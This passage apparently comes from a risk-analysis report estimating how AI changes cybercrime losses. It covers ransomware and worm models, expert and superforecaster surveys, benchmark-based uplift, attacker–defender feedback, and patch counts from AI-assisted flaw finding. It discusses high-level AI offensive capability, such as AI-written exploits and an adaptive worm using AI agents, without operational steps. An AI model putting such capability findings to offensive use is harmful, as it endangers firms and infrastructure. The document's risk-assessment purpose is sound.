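Among the steps, running malicious code improves most, from 50% to 61%. However, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the project, attributes most of the late-2025 rise in the success probability estimated by this scenario's human experts to gaining administrator rights. This result uses the experts' full ranges, so it isn't strictly comparable with most likely values, but the two panels' estimates would lead a defender to protect different steps.

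The experts' reasons help explain why the other three ratios are small. Some human experts argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to new groups. A newcomer has to be accepted by an operator, and LockBit asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought new groups could work alone with old, freely available ransomware code, but victims may not take a threat from an unknown group seriously. The simulated experts thought ransoms depend more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's skill. The human experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

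### Why the simulated total looks no higher than the baseline

The Monte Carlo simulation uses the whole range for each factor. Its results for total annual loss are:

| AI level | 5th percentile | Mode | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Saturation | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The mode, or single most likely value, is $103 million. That it nearly equals the $102 million baseline doesn't mean late-2025 AI makes no difference, because the baseline is a product of most likely values, and the most likely value of a product can be far lower than the product of the most likely values.

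Suppose an attack has five steps, and an analyst thinks each step's success probability is either 80% (with 60% confidence) or 20% (with 40% confidence). The most likely value for each step is 80%, and multiplying the five values gives 33%. However, the chance that all five steps have the high value is only 8%. The most likely combination is three high values and two low ones, which multiply to about 2%.

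In the ransomware model with late-2025 AI, multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives 11%, but the mode of the simulated success probability is 1.6%. Simulating the baseline would also give a lower success probability than multiplying its most likely values, so a fair comparison needs the same statistic from the same procedure on both sides. Murray and colleagues divide the simulated mean with AI by the simulated mean at baseline, and on that measure AI increases losses in this scenario.

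The expected annual loss is the mean, not the mode. If the simulated losses were lognormal with the 5th and 95th percentiles in the table, the mean would be about $450 million with late-2025 AI, more than four times the mode, and about $780 million at saturation. These figures are rough and probably somewhat high, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, unlike the distributions in the simulation.

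For late-2025 AI, the 95th percentile of the total is about 200 times the 5th. The corresponding ratio is 34 for success probability, 16 for the number of groups, 8 for attempts per group and 7 for recovery cost. The total would vary by a factor of about 30,000 if all four were at their low ends together or at their high ends together, but independent errors rarely coincide that way. Combining the four spreads as independent errors on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of about 200, in line with the simulation.

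By the same calculation, knowing the success probability exactly would still leave a 50-fold range. An excellent uplift trial would therefore narrow the estimate but leave most of the uncertainty about dollar losses. Murray and colleagues likewise find that no single factor explains the spread.

### Results across the nine scenarios

Expected losses rise with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios and fall in two:

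| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected loss | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | OC1 | Rises most | Better personalised emails, more attacks |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Rises | More attacks, but no gain in success probability |
| Phishing to sell network access | OC2 | Rises | At least one factor falls, but others outweigh it |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Rises | At least one factor falls, but others outweigh it |
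| Ransomware, small firms | OC3 | Rises | More groups, more successes |
| Ransomware, large firms | OC3 | Falls | Success probability rises, but ransom estimates fall |
| Sabotage of a small power company | OC4 | Rises | Successful attacks grow more than against a large one |
| Sabotage of a large power company | OC4 | Rises | Little help with sophisticated exploits before saturation |
| State espionage | OC5 | Falls | All four factors fall |

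Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefit more from AI. In every scenario, expected losses are higher at saturation than with late-2025 AI.

Murray and colleagues' Shapley values give each factor's share of the change in losses, but not the size of that change. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2 and success probability by 0.8, and leaves loss per success unchanged. Expected losses rise by 44%. The logarithms of the four ratios are 0.41, 0.18, −0.22 and 0, and dividing each by the sum of their absolute values gives shares of 50%, 22%, −28% and 0%. If each logarithm were a tenth as large, the shares would be the same, but expected losses would rise by only about 4%.

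No factor dominates across the nine scenarios, and the shares are less extreme at saturation than with late-2025 AI. The attack steps that gain most overall are getting in, running code and causing the final damage, but getting in has a negative share in some scenarios.

### The two apparent falls

One reason for the falls is that the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. Small reductions compound when a model multiplies many inputs. If AI lowered each of ten inputs by 5%, the expected loss would fall by about 40%.

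The other reason is that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the mean. In a mild case from the small-firm model, the most likely recovery cost rises by 8% between late-2025 AI and saturation, from $703,000 to $761,000, while its 95th percentile falls by 17%, from $1.84 million to $1.53 million. The PERT formula, which weights the most likely value four times as heavily as each end of the range, gives a mean of about $820,000 in both cases. The mean would have fallen if the baseline had been more lopsided.

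A lasting fall in losses is implausible anyway, because attackers can stop using a tool that hinders them, but Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI. According to the simulated experts, a leading state agency could probably limit the friction. "No clear uplift" is therefore a better reading of these two results than "AI reduces losses". Modellers could remove the effect of the ranges by asking experts for the ratio to the baseline and multiplying the whole baseline distribution by that ratio.

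### What "current" and "saturated" mean now

The late-2025 level that Murray and colleagues call "state of the art" only roughly describes the AI of the time. On Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks it attempted. The researchers represented this result as an AI that solves the 19 easiest of 42 tasks.

For BountyBench, they used the best agent's results at finding flaws. It had solved five of the 47 tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve those 14. It had actually solved only two of them, along with three much harder tasks. *BountyBench* (2025) also reports that the agent had up to three attempts at each task, so its results overstate its reliability. But the public results didn't include newer models, so the level they assumed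 may have been too low even in late 2025.

On Cybench, saturation arrived even before Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the tasks that Anthropic ran, and Opus 4.6 solved all of them, as *Section 3* reports. Since each factor in the ransomware model depends on only one benchmark, an analyst can update the two separately. Cybench determines the estimates for reaching other machines, encrypting files, the chance of payment, the ransom and the recovery cost. BountyBench determines the number of groups, the attempts per group and the first three steps. Multiplying the most likely values again gives:

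| Cybench | BountyBench | Annual loss compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Late 2025 | 2.5 times |
| Saturated | Late 2025 | 2.7 times |
| Late 2025 | Saturated | 5.3 times |
| Saturated | Saturated | 5.7 times |

Saturating Cybench hardly changes the estimate, and nearly all of the remaining increase depends on BountyBench. The human experts' estimates were also much more sensitive to BountyBench, and SaferAI attributes this to its harder and more realistic tasks. The AI models of 2026 are far better at finding and exploiting real flaws than the agents of early 2025, so the ratio has probably risen well above 2.7 for attackers with unrestricted access, though measuring the rise would require new BountyBench results.

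The 5.7 figure is not an upper limit either, because AI models can keep improving beyond saturation. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did modestly better than Mythos Preview in cyber tests, according to Ho. SaferAI is working on adding other inputs to its risk models, including results from simulated networks, records of what AI agents do during tests, and reports of real incidents.

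## A model of rare, very large worm attacks

None of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios involves a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without the attacker having to break into each one. Some worms only send spam or clog networks, but data-damaging worms wipe, encrypt or corrupt files on many machines. WannaCry and NotPetya, both released in 2017, were data-damaging worms and may have been the most expensive cyberattacks ever.

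Averages over common crimes miss rare, very large worm attacks. In the ransomware model, small firms suffer about 128 successful attacks a year, but only two data-damaging worms caused at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025. If WannaCry cost $1 billion and NotPetya $10 billion, the average is under $1 billion a year, but all of that damage came in 2017, so an estimate based on any other single year would put the risk at zero.

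Halstead and Righetti, at GovAI, therefore built a separate model for these worms. It covers worms that can't change their own code after release, and counts only economic damage.

### Why powerful exploits are the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives administrator rights or higher, and works against more than 10 million systems.

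Their main evidence that such exploits are the bottleneck is the leak of EternalBlue, an elite exploit that analysts at the US National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year developing. A group known as the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it on 14 April 2017. North Korea's WannaCry used it four weeks later, and Russia's NotPetya used it in June. Prices are also evidence. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, and if tens of thousands of professional hackers could write one, the extra supply would drive that price down.

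The leak also suggests that building a destructive worm is hard even with a working exploit. Anyone could download EternalBlue, yet no lone hacker released a worm as destructive as WannaCry before most users had installed Microsoft's fix. Even WannaCry, which state hackers wrote, contained serious errors. Russia may already have had elite exploits that it was saving for espionage, in which case the leak let it build a worm without using up one of those exploits but removed no technical barrier.

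### Capability and willingness

The model estimates the chance that each group of attackers releases a data-damaging worm within a year:

Chance of an attack = capability × willingness

Capability is the chance that members of the group can build the worm, which requires both an elite exploit and all the other work. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would release the worm if able to. Halstead and Righetti group attackers by the highest operational capacity level they can reach. Each cell below gives their own median estimate, then the median expert's and the median superforecaster's (superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments):

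| Attackers | Willing | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyists | 99%, 90%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% |
| OC2, lone professionals | 85%, 85%, 99% | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% |
| OC3, groups of ten | 4%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% |
| OC4, states such as North Korea | 4%, 57%, 18% | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% |
| OC5, the most capable states | 3%, 35%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% |

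Everyone agrees that the people most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. Lone hackers released many worms before 2005, when security was weaker. Today there are perhaps a million hobbyists and 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals, so at least one would very likely be willing to release a worm.

The estimates of willingness differ most for criminal groups. Halstead and Righetti estimate theirs at 4% because a worm that spreads everywhere attracts police attention. A Ukrainian group built the Conficker worm in 2008 and infected about 10 million machines but never used them for a major attack, apparently for fear of prosecution. Worms have also paid badly. WannaCry's ransom accounts received about $250,000, while North Korea later stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange. The median superforecaster's estimate of 90% is hard to reconcile with this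 record, although OC3 also includes terrorist organisations, which may care less about prosecution.

If p is one group's chance of an attack, the chance that at least one group attacks is

P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)(1 − p5)

For example, the researchers' own medians for OC4 give 33% × 100% × 4% = 1.3%. Multiplying medians in this way is only a rough substitute for their Monte Carlo simulation, but it shows where the risk comes from:

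| Attackers | Researchers | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | Under 0.1% | About 0% | Under 0.1% |
| OC3 | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 11% |
| OC4 | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| OC5 | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one attack | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The historical rate is about 13% a year. The experts' medians imply almost three times that rate, with most of the risk coming from the most capable states. In the superforecasters' medians, most of the risk comes from criminal groups and middle-ranking states. A government would respond very differently to these two threats.

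The model multiplies P by the damage from one attack to get expected annual damage. It counts only the first major worm of the year because that worm could change the risk of a second one, either by prompting firms to improve their security or by inspiring copycats.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

The best evidence on NotPetya comes from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. They added up $1.8 billion of losses reported by eight large firms outside Ukraine. They then compared the profits of those firms' customers with those of similar firms that had no link to a victim, and estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

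Society may have lost less than that, because rivals gained some of the victims' sales and other sales were only delayed. It may also have lost more, because the study leaves out governments and Ukrainian companies, and about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti's rough correction for these omissions gives $17 billion.

Halstead and Righetti also tried a different method, which gives a much lower estimate. In a news article, Ukraine's finance minister put the country's loss at 0.5% of GDP, or about $1,100 per infected machine. Adjusting that cost for average income in each affected country gives $2.6 billion worldwide. In the same article, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations". Halstead and Righetti put more weight on the study and settle on about $10 billion.

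The evidence on WannaCry is weaker. The worm infected about 230,000 machines, roughly a third as many as NotPetya. At NotPetya's cost per machine, the damage would be about $4 billion, which Halstead and Righetti treat as an upper bound because WannaCry did less harm to each machine. Scaling up from losses at English hospitals gives about $1 billion on their preferred assumptions. But two published estimates of the health service's losses imply global damage of $4.4 billion and $68 billion if those losses were proportional to the world economy's. Their range of $1–4 billion is therefore mostly a judgement.

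### The argument for worst cases near $100 billion

Both worms could have done far more damage. WannaCry stopped encrypting files if it could reach a certain web address, so a researcher who registered that address halted most of the damage after about seven hours. NotPetya entered firms through Ukrainian accounting software and spread only within their networks. Microsoft had also released a fix for the flaw both worms used before either attack, whereas no machine would be patched against a worm that used an unknown flaw.

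Halstead and Righetti compare several estimates of a worst case in or around 2017:

| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Defenders never react |
| The whole world loses 0.5% of GDP, like Ukraine | $408 billion | Depends on the minister's figure |
| Victims replace 5% of the world's 2 billion computers at $500 each | $50 billion | Leaves out lost business |
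| The insurer Lloyd's models a worm that spreads by email | $85–193 billion | Gives little basis for its estimates of lost revenue |

For the replacement of computers, the researchers print $25 billion, but their inputs multiply to $50 billion.

The WannaCry extrapolation is too sensitive to its assumptions to be much use alone. Eight more hours of spread would give 24 million infected machines and $210 billion of damage, or almost $9,000 per machine. Lloyd's scenarios imply about $2,600 per machine, which would reduce the total to about $62 billion. The lower figure is probably more realistic for a very large outbreak, because a firm that loses a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less damage per machine. Infection would also slow as the worm ran out of new machines and defenders disconnected theirs.

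For these reasons, Halstead and Righetti consider damage much above $100 billion less plausible. A worst case near $100 billion is reasonable as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on Lloyd's scenarios, and no worm has come close to causing that much damage.

Security has also improved. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern monitoring tools can detect a machine that suddenly contacts thousands of others. The researchers therefore treat $150 billion as a rough upper bound for an attack today. Their lower bound is $10 billion in their discussion of damage but $1 billion in their results.

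The choice of lower bound affects the median more than the mean. Suppose damage is lognormal and the two bounds are its 5th and 95th percentiles. With a lower bound of $10 billion, the median is $39 billion and the mean is $54 billion. Lowering the bound to $1 billion reduces the median to $12 billion but the mean only to $39 billion, because the largest attacks account for much of the mean.

### Turning a trial result into dollars

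To estimate the effect of AI, Halstead and Righetti suppose that a study at the end of 2025 shows that 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers (OC2) with access to the best AI models can develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Developing the exploit includes finding the flaws and writing the code. By default, they assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards.

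This is the clearest published example of converting a trial-like result into expected losses. The people, task and time limit in the hypothetical study all correspond to one factor in the loss model. The experts consulted by Murray and colleagues, by contrast, had to infer what criminals could do from tasks that AI models solve alone.

The conversion still takes judgement. The simplest approach is to replace the OC2 hackers' 0.1% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, recalculate P, multiply by the damage and subtract the baseline. But the model assumes that everyone at a given level is equally capable, while the study finds that a quarter of them are. An analyst could enter the result as a 25% chance that the whole group is capable. Or he could enter 100%, since a quarter of 10,000 hackers is 2,500 people. With the researchers' own medians for everything else, the two choices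 give:

| OC2 exploit capability | Chance of an OC2 attack | Added damage per year, at $10 billion per attack | Added damage per year, at $150 billion per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7% | $0.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 100% | 6.8% | $0.7 billion | $9.8 billion |

The choice changes the answer fourfold. Neither option is quite right, because the hackers who can write the exploit may not be the ones willing to release a worm. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

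They and the survey's respondents re-estimated what each group of attackers could do if the study had found the 25% result, rather than relying on this substitution. This matters most for the experts, whose median estimate of the chance that an OC2 hacker can do the other work rounds to 0%. With that value, OC2 hackers pose no risk however many elite exploits they have. Any increase in risk must then come from AI helping with the other work too, or from stronger groups. Both are plausible, since an AI that writes excellent exploits is probably also good at writing the rest of a worm.

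In the model, expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1–10 billion a year. The uncertainty is large, since each group's 90% interval for expected damage spans a factor of 10 to 100.

### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts answered, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered again, so the experts' medians for capability and willingness come from four people. The researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents had no chance to discuss their answers with each other.

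The first round also asked for the overall risk in 2026 directly, without the model:

| Estimate for 2026 | Respondent | Baseline | With the 25% result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that causes at least $10 billion of damage | Median expert | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| | Median superforecaster | About 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
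| | Median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

Halstead and Righetti summarise these results as a rough tripling of the chance of a $10 billion attack and a two- to fivefold rise in total expected damage.

The forecasters' ratios are more believable than their dollar totals. Expected damage rises by $52 billion for the median expert and $23 billion for the median superforecaster, far more than the model's $1–10 billion. Part of the gap arises because the totals include later worms as well as the first. Halstead and Righetti also find the forecasters' baselines implausible, since they are at least ten times the historical average. Multiplying that average of about $1 billion by two to five would add $1–4 billion a year, in line with the model.

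Part of the gap comes from small probabilities of very large losses. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If the damage were about $5 trillion, near the middle of that range, this would add $5 billion to expected damage, which is half of the $10 billion baseline. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but using 0.01% would cut the $5 billion to $0.5 billion.

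The direct answers also don't match the respondents' own estimates of the factors. The experts' median estimates for capability and willingness imply a 38% chance of a data-damaging worm each year at baseline, while the median expert put the chance of a $10 billion worm at about 12%. These figures are consistent if only about a third of such worms would cause that much damage, but the model's higher lower bound is based on the assumption that nearly all of them would.

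Individual answers varied even more than the medians. For every level of attacker, estimates of willingness ran from near zero to above 60%. Some experts gave OC4 states a 1–5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while several others gave them more than 50%.

### Safeguards and early access for defenders

The survey compared unrestricted open release with two other policies. Under one, companies keep the model's weights private, train it to refuse requests for exploits, and fix weaknesses in those refusals. Under the other, four large software companies and three groups of vetted security testers get the unrestricted model for four months, after which anyone can download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected either policy to lower the chance of a $10 billion worm. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect.

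Respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals, because stronger groups could get around them or steal the model. In the worm model, that could still prevent much of the added risk, since lone hackers are willing to launch such an attack but unable to. However, the survey's version of this policy assumes that no downloadable model is meaningfully better than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so safeguards probably have a smaller effect than respondents estimated.

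Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough for defenders. Google's security researchers reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the critical flaws it disclosed to them in 2021. Halstead and Righetti think it takes between two weeks and three months for 90% of users to install a fix for widely used software. At the slow end, fixing a flaw and installing the fix take about 140 days in total, so even a flaw that defenders find on the first day would still be open on many machines when attackers get the model. At the fast end, they take about 66 days, which would leave defenders nearly two months to find flaws. AI could help vendors write fixes faster, but it does less to get users to install them.

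### Whether the models of 2026 meet the condition

The median expert expected AI to meet the 25% condition in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the summary of Halstead and Righetti's report. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. All these forecasts predate Claude Mythos, and the researchers now consider them conservative.

In early 2026, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. It also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the fix becoming available. This speed matters for worms because WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw for which Microsoft had already released a fix that many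 users had not installed.

None of the Mythos exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed meets their full definition of "elite". The closest gives complete remote control of a machine running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by the victim, but FreeBSD runs on too few machines for it to qualify. These results also came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, so they don't show what a lone hacker could do. Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted organisations, so the researchers do not think the condition has been met. They say a downloadable model as capable as Mythos but without safeguards might meet it.

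Developments since then suggest that the forecast dates were several years too late. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Open-weight models may already match Mythos Preview if their usual lag has held. Nobody has published the three-month study, so the share of lone hackers who could develop an elite exploit is unknown.

That share may jump suddenly. As long as an AI agent needs a skilled person to direct it, each improvement helps a few more hackers. But if an agent can do the whole job alone, almost everyone with access to it can get the exploit, including the million or so hobbyists. One new AI model could then raise the share from nearly zero to well over 25%, and a risk estimate based on 25% would be too low.

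AI could also make elite exploits unnecessary. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over and uses AI agents to devise a different attack for each machine it meets, so fixing one flaw would not stop it. The researchers built their prototype in an isolated virtual environment, as Scientific American reports, so it gives no estimate of how far such a worm would spread across real firms. Halstead and Righetti leave such worms out of their model, but note that the worms could become a threat before lone hackers can develop elite exploits.

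## Defender response and links between factors

Halstead and Righetti count only the first major worm of each year because the first could change the risk of a second. Ordinary cybercrime has similar links between events. Criminals have a reason to attack more when they succeed more often, and victims have a reason to improve their defences when they lose more. An attack also can't shut down a firm that is already shut down. Multiplying four separately estimated factors leaves out these links.

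### Factors that move together

Suppose an analyst expects AI to double the number of attempts and multiply the success probability by 1.7. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.4 times the loss. If both ratios are uncertain, the average loss ratio is the product of their means plus their covariance.

The covariance is positive if high values of one ratio tend to occur with high values of the other, and negative if they tend to occur with low ones. Suppose the attempts ratio is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the success ratio 1.2 or 2.2. Their means are still 2 and 1.7, but the average loss depends on how they pair up:

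| How the two ratios vary | Covariance | Average loss compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 3.4 times |
| Together (3 with 2.2, 1 with 1.2) | +0.5 | 3.9 times |
| In opposite directions (3 with 1.2, 1 with 2.2) | −0.5 | 2.9 times |

The ratios might vary together because both depend on how capable AI becomes, or they might vary in opposite directions if AI mainly attracts newcomers who rarely succeed.

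A defence that improves in every case changes the means, so covariance doesn't cover it. Suppose firms respond to the extra attacks with better monitoring, which cuts the success probability by 30%. The success ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.7 × 0.7 = 1.19, and the loss is 2 × 1.19, or about 2.4 times the baseline, instead of 3.4. The 30% cut in success probability removes over 40% of the increase in losses that AI caused.

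### Whether feedback breaks the model

The critic who wanted experts to estimate total damage directly also objected that cyber losses are non-linear. The number of attacks could rise sharply once they become very profitable, and defenders could spend more once they lose too much. Attackers also use up the easiest targets. SaferAI's developers agreed that their models, which treat the factors as independent, don't capture such effects well.

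A small model can show how much this matters. Let *u* be AI's direct effect on success probability, before anyone responds. Let S be the success ratio after both sides respond, A the attempts ratio and R = A × S the loss ratio. Suppose attempts respond to success, so A = S^*a*, and defences respond to losses, so S = *u* × R^(−*d*). Solving these equations gives

R = *u*^((1 + *a*) / (1 + *d*(1 + *a*)))

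If *a* = 1, a 10% higher success probability attracts 10% more attempts. If *d* = 0.5, a 10% rise in losses prompts defences that cut success by about 5%. With *u* = 1.7, the results are:

| Attackers' response (*a*) | Defenders' response (*d*) | Loss compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 0 | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 times |

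A model without feedback gives 1.7 in every row. That figure is too low when *d* is below *a*/(1 + *a*) and too high when *d* is above it, so knowing only that a model omits feedback isn't enough to determine the direction of its error. Murray and colleagues don't estimate either response.

Losses also depend on how quickly defenders respond. If attackers respond immediately but defenders respond only after six months, with *d* = 0.5, losses are 2.9 times the baseline in the first half of the year and 1.7 times in the second, an average of 2.3 times the baseline over the year.

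The objection is most damaging where the number of attempts jumps instead of rising gradually. Suppose an attempt costs a criminal $2,000 and a success earns him $50,000. At a 3% success rate he loses $500 per attempt on average, and at 5% he gains $500. That modest increase in the success rate could make a common attack out of one that almost nobody tries, and no constant value of *a* would describe the change.

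SaferAI's developers mentioned copulas, functions that link separate probability distributions, as a possible remedy. Using them would require experts to estimate extra parameters, which they might do badly. A copula also describes only how uncertain quantities vary together, so it wouldn't by itself represent defenders who react six months late.

Annual loss still equals attackers times attempts times success probability times loss per success, provided all four values describe conditions after attackers and defenders have responded. Estimating each factor with the others held at baseline avoids counting a benefit twice, but it leaves out these responses, which the analyst has to add in a separate step.

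### Firms that suffer several attacks

If successful attacks arrive at random, at an average of λ per firm per year, the share of firms hit at least once in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). If AI raises λ from 0.5 to 1.5, the number of successful attacks triples, but the share of firms hit only doubles, from 39% to 78%.

The ratio that applies to losses depends on how much more a victim loses in a repeat attack. Criminals can steal money from the same firm three times, so losses from stolen money can triple. A trade secret loses most of its value the first time a competitor gets it, so losses from stolen trade secrets come closer to doubling.

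Shutdowns fall in between. Suppose each lasts three weeks, the average recovery time in Sophos' surveys, and an attack during a shutdown neither extends it nor starts another. A firm then has λ / (1 + λ × 3/52) shutdowns a year on average. Tripling λ from 0.5 to 1.5 raises shutdowns from 0.49 to 1.38 a year, a factor of 2.8, so the correction is small. It becomes large only at much higher rates. Tripling λ from 10 to 30, for example, raises shutdowns by a factor of only 1.7. The ransomware model for small firms has about 128 successful attacks a year in total, so its rate per firm is far lower than that.

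Saturation comes sooner when attacks cluster on the same firms. If the same attacks all fell on half of the firms, the share of firms hit would rise from 32% to 48%, a factor of 1.5. Repair costs can also grow more slowly than the number of infected machines. Halstead and Righetti point out that cleaning 100 million devices may cost less than 100 times as much as cleaning one million, because technicians can reuse the same methods.

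### What AI-assisted defence has achieved

How strongly defenders can respond depends partly on how much AI helps them. AI models are now very good at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of that skill, they found under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

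Project Glasswing is the largest public test of AI-assisted defence. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

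Outsiders can't check most of the partners' work, but Anthropic also searches open-source software and publishes counts. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, the September figures from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

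| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | Not given on the same basis | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that candidates are unchecked hypotheses, so 37,966 is not a count of real flaws. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. From May to November, maintainers received about 3,500 more reports but released only 532 more patches, so the number of reports without a patch roughly tripled, to about 4,500. Some of these reports are false alarms, because Anthropic sent many of them without outside review.

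Repairs continue but are falling further behind discovery, and critics see a failure in these numbers. The security expert Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, after the May report, that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes as of November, 15 more than in September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the gap between the 217 and the 629 to two ways of counting. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic. The wider count rose by 208 between September and November. VulnCheck and Anthropic both have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck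 sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model.

Some of the flaws are also less serious than Claude rated them. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

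To estimate how much these patches reduce losses, an analyst would need to know which flaws criminals would otherwise have used. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Attackers may have had little use for the other 440, or the fixes may have come first. Counting every patch as a prevented attack would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

### Patch speed

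A patch protects a firm only once the firm installs it. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch high- and critical-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found. Firms that fix their own code can be faster. Users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

AI also helps attackers work out a flaw by studying its fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports software researcher Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build exploits from public clues, which makes it less useful to keep a flaw secret while preparing the fix.

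Suppose firms take 30 days on average to install a patch, with the same chance of installing it each day, and attackers need 20 days to write an exploit. About 51% of firms are still unpatched when the exploit is ready, and the average firm is exposed for 30 × e^(−20/30) ≈ 15 days. If AI cuts the time to write an exploit to one day, 97% of firms are still unpatched when it is ready, and the average exposure rises to 29 days. Firms would have to cut their average installation time from 30 days to about 16 to bring the average exposure back to 15 days.

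A rush to patch can also cause losses for firms that nobody attacks. A website that restricts access until a fix is ready loses visitors, but the four-factor formula omits this loss because it includes only losses from successful attacks.

### Who gains first and who gains more

Attackers can use a new exploit as soon as it works, while firms may have to test a fix before installing it. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect better AI to raise the risk of worms in the first two weeks to three months after a model's release, unless governments or software companies speed up patching.

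Firms have become faster at installing patches. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took around 100 days for half of users to install a patch. After attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021, 80% of servers had the patch within ten days and over 92% within 23 days, though the servers' owners probably acted faster because the attacks were in the news.

Over a longer period, defenders have an advantage because they can search software for flaws before releasing it. Halstead and Righetti think this could start to help 6 to 12 months after new AI tools appear, as checked software replaces older versions. Major attacks also prompt investment in security, which probably helped to make worms rarer after 2005. But companies may write more software, with more flaws in it, and AI may keep finding flaws in programs already in use. The researchers therefore leave open which side gains in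 the long run.

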